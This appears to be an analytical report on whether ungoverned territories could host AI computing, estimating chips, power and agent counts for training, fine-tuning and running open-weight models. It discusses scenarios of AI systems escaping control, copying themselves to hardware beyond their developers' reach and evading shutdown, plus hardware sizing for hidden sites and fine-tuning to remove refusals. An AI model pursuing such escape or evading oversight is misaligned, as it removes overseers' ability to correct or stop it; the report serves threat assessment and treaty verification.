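# Could ungoverned territories host AI computing at meaningful scale?

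## The question, the terms and the order of the assessment

Ungoverned territories are areas where no recognised state reliably enforces law. Militias, breakaway authorities or corrupt officials often rule them instead. Some already host businesses that depend on steady electricity and a good internet connection, such as scam compounds on the Thai-Myanmar border and cryptocurrency mines in several breakaway regions. Artificial intelligence needs both too, so some people fear that these places could host AI systems that no government could switch off.

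Physical scale is one reason for doubt. In February 2025 Thailand cut off all the electricity it sold to five border areas of Myanmar, a total of 20.37 megawatts, according to The Nation's *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar* (2025). Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center in September 2026, had about 946 megawatts for its computers alone, according to an estimate in *Colossus 2* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites. By November the New Carlisle site of Amazon and Anthropic had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The entire Thai supply to the five areas, including what households used, would have powered about 2% of either site.

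However, two percent of a very large number can still be a lot of computing, and many uses of AI need far less than the largest data center provides. The answer therefore depends on the site and what it would be used for.

### What AI computing consists of

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training is the long calculation that produces the weights from data. Researchers measure it in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Inference means running the finished model, either to answer questions or to act as an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer over many steps. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run inference without having trained the model, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

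Both kinds of work run mostly on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs (the best known) and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *Data centers* defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that have a common owner or operator and run such hardware. That definition has no minimum size, so a few racks in a compound would qualify. Epoch AI's ranking, however, generally starts at about 100 megawatts of planned capacity, with a lower threshold outside the United States, so a small site's absence from it is not evidence that the site doesn't exist.

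Because accelerators differ widely in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Colossus 2 uses newer chips, which amount to about 1.11 million H100-equivalents at a capital cost of $35.8 billion. Dividing the site's power and capital cost by that number gives about 850 watts and $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Each H100-equivalent performs at best about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format common in AI work. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, not memory or the links between chips, which also determine whether a group of accelerators can hold and run a given model.

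Power, in megawatts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity. Energy, in megawatt-hours, is the amount it uses over time, so a site drawing one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour. A site that gets one megawatt for 12 hours a day receives as much energy as a site that gets half a megawatt around the clock, but without batteries its computers are off half the time. A training run can save its progress and resume later, but an agent that has to watch something all night needs uninterrupted power. The useful figure is therefore firm power, the power available at every hour, rather than the maximum printed on a generator or transformer.

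Facility power is the power that the computing hardware draws, called IT power, plus cooling and electrical losses. Where Epoch AI lacks specific evidence, it assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at sites of the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. Its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

### Which territories count as ungoverned

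Governments claim nearly all land, so the definition of ungoverned territory has to rest on control rather than legal claims. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) write in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a government may have a legal claim over an ordinary data center, but its ability to restrict the computing inside depends on its power to enforce, the cooperation of companies and international agreements.

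Their data also show that control over a data center can come from abroad. In a set of 775 data center projects outside the United States, American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and the US government can put pressure on those companies wherever their data centers are. An assessor should therefore ask who operates a site as well as who governs the territory. If a multinational cloud company operates a warehouse in a lawless district, some state can still reach it through the company.

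Ungoverned territory comes in three main kinds, with different strengths as hosts.

Militia enclaves are small areas controlled by an armed group, often along a border. The Myanmar towns opposite Thailand are the standard example. These enclaves tend to have no utilities of their own. Myanmar's state newspaper said in January 2025 that other countries, not Myanmar, supplied the scam centers with power and internet. A neighboring country can cut off such a supply, but The Nation reported that, according to a resident of one border town, scam centers there kept working on generators after Thailand cut its supply.

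Breakaway regions are larger and better organised. Abkhazia, which separated from Georgia in the 1990s, has an administration, border controls and a power company, though few states recognise it. Such a region can offer a megawatt-scale grid connection, but its officials would know about the connection, collect payment for it and might cut it off when homes run short of power.

The remaining kind is a lawless district in a weak state. The country has a recognised government, and a national utility may serve the district, but police and inspectors stay away or take bribes. Bulky equipment is easier to bring in because goods can enter through ordinary ports. The operator is protected only as long as its local arrangement lasts, and foreign governments can complain to the national government.

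A strong state under sanctions is a different case from an ungoverned territory, although people often mention the two together. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun describes a self-copying AI that defenders shut down in one place, only for it to reappear in Russia, where they cannot go. He calls the scenario completely unrealistic with current models. Foreign police cannot enter a Russian data center, but the Russian state can, and it can cut the power to any building. Such a state can also give a site a power station, a customs service and an army, none of which a militia can match. Evidence about what Russia, Iran or North Korea could host therefore does not apply to a compound on the Moei River, which separates Myawaddy from Thailand.

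### What counts as meaningful scale

No agreed line separates a trivial amount of AI computing from a dangerous one. Draft international agreements on AI come closest to drawing it, because they have to set numerical thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several drafts. Four proposals would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The drafts also set thresholds for how fast a group of chips can calculate. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor any group of 16 or more H100s. Miotti and colleagues would require a license from 10^17 operations a second and prohibit groups of chips above 10^19, which is 5,000 to 10,000 H100s depending on the number format. Aguirre would set the prohibition ten times higher.

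The spread reflects disagreement about which activity is the dangerous one, so it makes more sense to judge each activity separately. Five cover the range:

- running a single copy of a capable model, for instance one agent that works without pause;
- running thousands of agents at once, which turns one capable worker into something like a large organisation;
- adapting an existing model, that is, training it a little further to add a skill or strip out its refusals;
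- training a new model at an earlier frontier level, comparable to the best of some years ago;
- training at today's frontier.

A territory might manage the first easily and have no prospect of the last, which also gets harder to reach over time. Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a site that doesn't grow loses half its size relative to the record in that time. Earlier frontier levels stay fixed and become easier to reach as chips and methods improve.

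This report assesses these activities at three hypothetical sites, with 100 kilowatts, 1 megawatt and 20 megawatts of firm power. The largest has roughly as much power as the whole Thai supply to the five border areas. The table uses Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 to account for cooling and losses, and assumes 850 watts per H100-equivalent, as at Colossus 2.

| Firm power of the site | Energy per day | Power left for computers | H100-equivalents it could run |
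|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts | 2.4 megawatt-hours | 71 kilowatts | about 84 |
| 1 megawatt | 24 megawatt-hours | 714 kilowatts | about 840 |
| 20 megawatts | 480 megawatt-hours | 14.3 megawatts | about 16,800 |

Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which would give 100, 1,000 and 20,000. Both sets of figures are upper limits that an operator would reach only with efficient recent chips, and enough of them to use all the power.

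Even so, the ceilings are high enough to matter. The smallest site would exceed the 16 H100s at which Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin, and the largest would violate the prohibition that Miotti and colleagues propose. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents each. A full 20-megawatt site would have had a sixth of that capacity, but it has only 1.5% of the capacity of the later Colossus 2.

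### Who raises the worry

Two groups of writers have reason to care about computing that no state controls. One studies AI systems that run outside human control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contains an early version of their concern, in which an AI agent released without safeguards copies itself across scattered data centers and funds itself by the methods of rogue states, such as cryptocurrency theft. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, told Ortutay about a similar path, in which an AI system arranges to run on an outside provider's hardware, where its developer can no longer unplug it. Thickstun replied, in effect, that the hardware is lacking, because today's best models need massive data centers just to run and few places in the world could host them. His objection is strongest against a service with millions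 of users and weaker against one copy of a smaller model, so the five activities need separate answers.

Sourbut (2026) explains in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect such an escape. They caution that nobody has yet confirmed a case on which to test their methods. They expect an escaped system to get computing power mainly from cloud providers or decentralised sources rather than from servers in militia-held territory.

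Territory matters more once somebody tries to stop the AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes containing a runaway AI by targeting what it runs on, including data centers, networks and power supplies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) judges shutdown technically fairly simple while the AI stays inside data centers, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Both plans need someone who can reach the hardware or cut off its supplies. A hostile militia could make a data center hard to reach even if shutting it down would be technically simple.

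Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) come closer to discussing ungoverned territory in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, where they argue that civil wars and failing institutions could make an AI system's misbehavior harder to observe, attribute and stop. The argument depends on local actors obtaining highly capable AI, and they call it the most speculative part of their study.

The other group writes about how to verify AI treaties and worries about people who cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less computing, enforcement would fail first at undeclared facilities. MIRI, a research institute that favors such a treaty, considers a secret network of many small sites in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. It doubts that the network could stay secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of locations. An escaped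 AI and a treaty violator would have different motives, but both would need the same power to run the same chips.

### The order of the assessment

An assessor first estimates the minimum chips and electricity the activity would need, then reviews what scam compounds and cryptocurrency mines are known to have. The next step is to test whether a site could get enough power, advanced chips, cooling, repair and network capacity. If a single site falls short, the assessor tests whether several small ones could work together. For any site that passes, the assessor asks whether anyone would notice it, and whether an operator with that much money and skill would do better to rent computing in an ordinary data center.

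One rule governs all of this: the scarcest input limits the site. If N is the number of H100-equivalents that a site can keep running, then

N = min(N_chips, N_power, N_cooling, N_repair)

where each term is the number that the input in question would support on its own. Network links enter differently, since they mainly decide which activities those chips can perform. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes the same point about whole regions: where grid capacity, water or connectivity is short, good software does not remove the barrier.

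Suppose the 20-megawatt site obtains accelerators equivalent to 200 H100s. They draw about 240 kilowatts with cooling and losses, leaving the other 19.8 megawatts unused for AI. A militia's control of a large power supply is therefore weak evidence of AI computing capacity without a count of its chips.

Inputs can sometimes substitute for one another, within limits. An operator with money can buy diesel generators, and one with spare electricity can use old, inefficient chips that a commercial data center would scrap. The assessor should account for these substitutions before taking the minimum across the inputs, counting only what the operator could buy and bring to that place.

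## Convert each AI activity into chips and electricity

The scarcest input limits a site, so an assessor has to know how many chips an activity needs and how much electricity those chips draw. Two short formulas give both numbers. For a training run,

chips = total FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

and for the electricity,

facility power = chips × power per chip, including overhead.

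Total FLOP is the size of the whole calculation, and seconds is how long the run lasts. Utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the American electric-power research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, gives 30–40% as typical for training. Epoch AI has also used a lower range, 15–35%.

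A chip's maximum speed depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and about half that, 990 trillion, on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Most models up to 2025 were trained in 16-bit, according to EPRI, though DeepSeek and Nvidia had already moved part of their training to 8-bit. The calculations below use the 16-bit speed. An 8-bit run could at best double the results, and would probably fall short of that.

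### Power per chip

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but it needs other hardware that also uses power. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s on the seabed would draw about 70 megawatts. Ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and switches would bring the total to about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100.

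Other estimates are similar. EPRI also uses 1.5 kilowatts. For training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, Epoch AI multiplied the 700 watts by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, which gives 1.7 kilowatts at peak. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs use about 40% of an AI data center's power, which would mean 1.75 kilowatts per H100.

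So 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent is a fair figure for a whole site, though a site full of H100s would need slightly more. At that rate, the three reference sites could run about 67, 670 and 13,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one kilowatt would raise these counts by half. The earlier ceiling of 16,800 for the largest site was based on chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, which need about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and losses.

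Older chips need more power for the same amount of computing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, and EPRI puts that cluster's power draw at 22 megawatts. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the cluster needed roughly 2.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. With A100s, the 20-megawatt site would have only about 7,000 H100-equivalents. An assessor who knows which chips a site has should use the figure for those chips instead of 1.5 kilowatts.

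### What the reference sites could train

Suppose the 20-megawatt site has its 13,000 H100-equivalents and runs them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. Rearranging the first formula gives

13,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The 1-megawatt site would reach about 2 × 10^24 in the same time, and the 100-kilowatt site about 2 × 10^23. Forty percent is the top of EPRI's range. At 15%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the largest site would reach only 1.5 × 10^25.

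The table compares this with the training compute of named models. The GPT-4 figure is derived from EPRI's estimate that Grok 3 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the other figures and labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at 20 megawatts | Time at 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 45 days | 2.4 years |
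| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 74 days | 4 years |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 years | 60 years |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5 months | 8 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 13 days | 8 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 22 days | 14 months |

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year. A full 20-megawatt site could do the calculations needed to train it in about six weeks. The smallest site would need nearly seven years to train Kimi K2.5, ten times as long as the 1-megawatt site, so it could not practically train a model of this class from scratch.

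Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview of September 2026. The true record is probably higher, because Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for newer leaders such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Larger runs are under way. Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion weights and one with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Grok 5 had not come out by early December.

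Energy use provides a rough check on the three-year figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, assuming that average draw was three quarters of the peak. The largest reference site receives 480 megawatt-hours a day, so it would need 21 months to receive that much. This is shorter than three years partly because a site with enough power for its peak draw uses less than that on average. Epoch AI's figures also imply that each chip ran faster than 40% of its 16-bit speed. Both figures rest on vague public statements by xAI, so an assessor should expect errors of about a factor of two.

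The two Chinese models in the table show how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier frontier model falls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Eight months after GPT-5, DeepSeek apparently needed about a seventh of the compute. EPRI cites research which found that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year.

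A 1-megawatt site could match the compute of Kimi K2.5's final training run in an estimated eight months. That estimate excludes the developer's experiments, and across the industry, experiments use roughly as much power as training does, according to Epoch AI. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an operator would have a reason to train such a model from scratch only if it wanted something that no available model could provide, even after some adaptation.

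### Longer runs need less power

The first formula divides by the number of seconds, so giving the same run three times as long cuts the chips and power it needs to a third. A run of GPT-4's size needs about 6,500 H100s and 10 megawatts to finish in 90 days, or about 2,200 H100s and 3.3 megawatts to finish in 270 days.

This raises the question of why a small site couldn't simply train for ten years. The answer is that a later start, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. Suppose that progress multiplies the useful work done per day by g for every year an operator waits before starting. If the operator has T years until its deadline and waits s of them, the finished run is worth

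g^s × (T − s).

This is largest when the run lasts 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms contribute a factor of 3 a year and cheaper hardware a factor of 1.35, so g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. An operator that already has its chips and can't replace them gains only from better algorithms, so its g is 3 and its best length is about 11 months. In that time the 20-megawatt site could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 30% of Grok 4's training compute.

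Actual training runs have been shorter. EPRI gives 90–100 days for GPT-4 and perhaps 120 for Grok 3. The longest disclosed run among recent large models, for Falcon-180B, took 180 days. A site with no competitors could train more slowly than a company can, but it would have to keep its chips working throughout.

Better chips also reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. Nvidia's B200 draws 1,000 watts, 300 more than an H100, but performs well over twice as many operations per second, so it does about 60% more work per watt. Epoch AI finds that the work per watt of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year.

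### Power at today's frontier

Frontier developers have used these savings to do more computation, so power per training run has still risen. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 megawatts in early 2023. By 2025, according to EPRI, xAI had trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 H100s at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts. The largest reference site has nearly as much power as GPT-4's cluster drew and about 13% of the xAI site's peak capacity.

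EPRI and Epoch AI explain the trend with one line of arithmetic. Growth in power equals growth in training compute, divided by growth in the length of runs times growth in efficiency. With historical rates this gives

4 / (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.3 times a year,

close to the growth of 2.2 times a year that they observed from 2018 to 2025.

The forecast assumes that compute keeps growing 4.2 times a year and that efficiency improves by 33–52% a year. It assumes the length of runs grows by only 10–20% a year, because companies in a race can't wait ever longer for results. Across many random combinations of values from the uncertain ranges, the median growth in power draw was 2.6 times a year, and most results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Starting from about 100 megawatts in early 2025, the largest run would draw 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030.

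The forecast may be too high. If runs stop getting longer, companies may accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. EPRI and Epoch AI didn't model whether anyone could supply that much power. Growth at the forecast rates would have put the largest run at roughly 300–500 megawatts by August 2026, but Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to that month, puts the record at just over 100 megawatts. Secrecy may explain much of the gap, since nobody can estimate the power of a run without some information about it. This doubt hardly matters for the reference sites, because 20 megawatts is too little for today's frontier runs even if growth stopped in 2025.

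Data centers have kept growing. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts of IT power, up from 946 in its early-November ranking, which made it the largest again, ahead of New Carlisle. It had the equivalent of about 1.48 million H100s, more than 100 times as many as the largest reference site could power.

Epoch AI makes these estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. When it knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the count by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise, it infers the power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable.

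According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Computing has therefore grown by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, which implies about 43% more computing per watt each year. This agrees well with the separate estimates of chip efficiency.

### Adapting an existing model

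Adapting a finished model usually takes far less computation than training one. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of new examples. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, counting only the weights in use. A token is a word or part of a word.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model with 235 billion weights, of which it uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which by the rule corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on one billion tokens, the text of roughly ten thousand books, would take 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. At 20% utilisation, the smallest site's 67 H100-equivalents would finish in under three hours.

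Memory is the tighter limit. Ordinary fine-tuning stores about 16 bytes for each of the 235 billion weights, or 3.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 47 H100s. The smallest site could barely hold that. Methods that keep the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones need much less memory.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The chips have to generate all the attempts before they can learn from them, and they work less efficiently while doing so. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5–20%. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight in use, in addition to the 6 for learning from it. Ten billion tokens of attempts with the same Qwen model would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about three days at the smallest site at 10%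 utilisation. A hundred billion tokens would take a month at that site and three days at the 1-megawatt site.

Further training has no natural upper limit, though. The training compute estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 differ by 10^26 FLOP, which very roughly indicates how much further training a frontier company may add to a model. The 20-megawatt site would need two and a half years to do that much at 10% utilisation. A 100-kilowatt site could therefore add a narrow skill or remove a model's refusals, but even 20 megawatts may be too little to raise a model's general ability the way a frontier company does.

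### Common mistakes in the conversion

Most of an AI company's chips serve customers or run experiments, so the company can't use all of them for one training run. Comparing a small site with the whole fleet, as people often do, therefore understates the site's size relative to a training run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the 20-megawatt site's 13,000 are less than 1% of that. But Transformer reports that a single run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which the company could hardly spare.

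A single data center can do several jobs at once. SpaceX, which now owns Colossus 2, stated in a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 there while renting capacity at its two Colossus sites to Anthropic. The 20-megawatt site should therefore be compared with the power used for one training run. It has about 13% of the power used to train Grok 4, whereas comparing it with a whole fleet gives 1% and makes it look far more harmless than it is.

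Confusing the different measures of power usually makes a site look more capable than it is. Dividing 20 megawatts by the 700 watts of a bare H100 gives 28,600 chips, more than twice what the site could run. Comparing the site's 20 megawatts, which include cooling and losses, with a published figure for IT power also overstates its size, because its own IT power is only about 14 megawatts. Capacity is also higher than consumption. Large AI data centers draw on average only 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI.

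A site with enough electricity may still lack the chips to use it, and overlooking this is the most serious mistake. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of server power. Filling the 20-megawatt site would therefore cost more than $400 million, excluding buildings, cooling and any markup for smuggling.

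## Find the least hardware that runs a capable model

The minimum hardware for running a trained model depends mainly on memory. An accelerator uses the model's weights every time it produces a token, and it works quickly only if those weights are in its own fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a large model has to be spread over several accelerators, usually the eight in one server.

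### How much memory a model needs

The memory for one copy of a model is roughly

memory = weights × bytes per weight + conversations × tokens per conversation × bytes per token.

The first term stays the same however many people or agents use the copy. The second grows with use because the server keeps intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recalculating them.

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes. Quantisation means storing the weights in fewer bits, so an 8-bit weight takes one byte and a 4-bit weight takes half a byte. This rounds the weights, which can make the model less accurate, so some developers train with the rounding already in place.

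Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Much of each model is divided into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Hyperstack, a cloud provider, says the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token. This design saves a great deal of calculation but no memory, because the router may pick any of the experts for the next token.

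A model with one trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, which leaves 140 for conversations. The server draws around 10 kilowatts, or 12 with cooling and losses, so the 100-kilowatt site could power eight of them.

### The strongest open-weight models of late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the leading open-weight model in early December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Its weights had been public for a month by then (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the main training run. The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, the same number as K3,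 so measurements of K3's hardware needs should also apply to K3.1 Pro.

At half a byte per weight, K3 would take 1,400 gigabytes. The files take 1,561, according to the cloud provider Spheron, because some parts stay in a more precise format. A server with eight B200s has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, which is 25 too few. Eight B300s, a later version of the same chip, have 2,304 gigabytes and leave about 743 free. An operator using H100s would need 32.

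GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is much smaller. According to vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.3*, the 8-bit version fits on eight H200s, which are H100s with more memory. A version with 4-bit experts takes about 465 gigabytes.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Memory for the weights | A server that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,561 GB | 8 B300s |
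| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | about 800 GB at 4 bits | 8 B200s |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | about 550 GB at 4 bits | 8 H100s, by memory alone |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 39 billion | 743 GB at 8 bits | 8 H200s |

A single server can therefore hold any of these models, so Thickstun's objection about massive data centers is wrong about hosting one copy of the best downloadable models.

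### What desktop machines can do

Some desktop computers have enough memory too. When a machine serves one conversation, it has to fetch every weight in use from memory for each token, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights in use.

The 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 819 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from around the start of 2025, uses 37 billion weights per token, or 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. The Mac's bandwidth therefore limits it to about 44 tokens a second. Awni Hannun, a machine-learning researcher at Apple, measured just over 20 tokens a second in March 2025. That December, the technology writer Jeff Geerling linked four Mac Studios and ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, at nearly 30 tokens a second.

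The 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 would barely fit on one 512-gigabyte machine. It uses about as many weights per token as DeepSeek-V3, so it should also generate about 20 tokens a second. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least four such machines and run at perhaps a third of that speed.

But agents read far more than they write. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of programmers working with an AI agent. The median request to DeepSeek-V4-Pro contained 88,000 tokens, and the median reply contained 413. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* explains that calculation speed limits how fast a model reads, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes. Desktop machines calculate slowly, so they are slow to read long requests.

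Reading 88,000 tokens with GLM-5.3 takes about 7 × 10^15 operations. A desktop machine that performs 30 trillion operations a second would need about four minutes, while eight H100s at 40% utilisation would need about two seconds. Usually about 95% of the text has already been processed in an earlier step, so a typical step would take the desktop about half a minute, 11 seconds to read the rest and 20 to write. But when the agent starts a helper with a fresh task, the machine has to read the helper's instructions from the beginning.

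One slow agent can therefore run in an ordinary flat, on a machine that draws a few hundred watts. Running it in ungoverned territory offers little advantage beyond a lower risk that police will shut it down.

### From one copy to a useful service

A server that produces text for one user spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Batching produces the next token for many conversations at once, so that they share each fetch. On eight GB300s (B300s paired with Nvidia's own processors), vLLM ran Kimi K3 at 111 tokens a second for a single user, or 14 per chip. In high-throughput configurations, it produced more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large model to check together, raised the single-user speed to 331 tokens a second.

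Batching slows each conversation in a mixture-of-experts model. Hundreds of conversations together use nearly all the experts, so the chips have to fetch nearly the whole model at every step. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro that is about 800 gigabytes, which eight B300s can fetch in about 13 milliseconds at their rated bandwidth. Each conversation then gets at most about 80 tokens a second, but a server running 384 conversations could produce up to 30,000 tokens a second in total.

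Quilici and colleagues ran about 380 agents at once on one server with eight B300s. Its fast memory had room for 43 million tokens of conversation, or about 112,000 per agent. With eight B200s, they had room for 22 million tokens and ran 196 agents, again about 112,000 each. A B300 has only 50% more memory than a B200, but the model's weights take up the same amount on both, so nearly twice as much is left for conversations.

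When the fast memory is full, the server can move conversations to ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower. The B200 server retrieved nearly 20% of the stored text from ordinary memory, and the B300 server just over 1%. Quilici and colleagues also found that H200s can run DeepSeek-V4-Pro for a few agents but can't keep up with newer chips at high loads, because they have too little memory.

The smallest machine that can load a model may be too small for sustained agent work, and the most common mistake is to quote it as if it were enough. Kimi K3 fits on eight B300s, but vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* advises using several servers for production traffic. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* plans for 16 GB200s or 32 H200s per copy of the model. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends at least 64 accelerators, according to the cloud company Northflank.

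The model can run on fewer chips than Moonshot's 64. Umans AI, which runs the model for customers and has no partnership with Moonshot, described a set-up with 16 B300s in two servers of eight, one to read the requests and the other to write the replies. An assessor who hears that a model runs on a certain machine should ask how many agents the machine can serve, how fast, and with how much text in each conversation.

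### Agents at the three reference sites

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. NVIDIA reports that, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 30 tokens a second for each agent, an H200 served 1.4 agents and a GB300 served 57.5. Eight GB300s would therefore serve 460 agents, fairly close to the 384 in the other test, which used longer conversations.

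Kimi K3 needs far more hardware per agent than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. vLLM's largest configuration for 16 GB200s handles 56 agents at once, and a similar one for 16 AMD chips handles 48. That is about 3.5 agents per GB200, compared with about 25 per B200 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The table converts these measurements into agents per site, assuming each H200 needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and losses. A server with eight B200s or B300s draws about 14 kilowatts, or 20 with overhead, so the three sites could power 5, 50 and 1,000 of these servers.

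| Model and chips | 100 kilowatts | 1 megawatt | 20 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H200s | 90 | 930 | 19,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on B200s | 980 | 9,800 | 196,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on B300s | 1,900 | 19,000 | 384,000 |
| Kimi K3 on B200s or GB200s | 110 | 1,400 | 28,000 |

These are upper limits for sites that use all their power on the chips named. The H200 row is low partly because its test required a minimum speed, so an operator who accepted slower agents could run more of them. The agents also need ordinary computers to run programs and tests, and both benchmarks leave those computers out.

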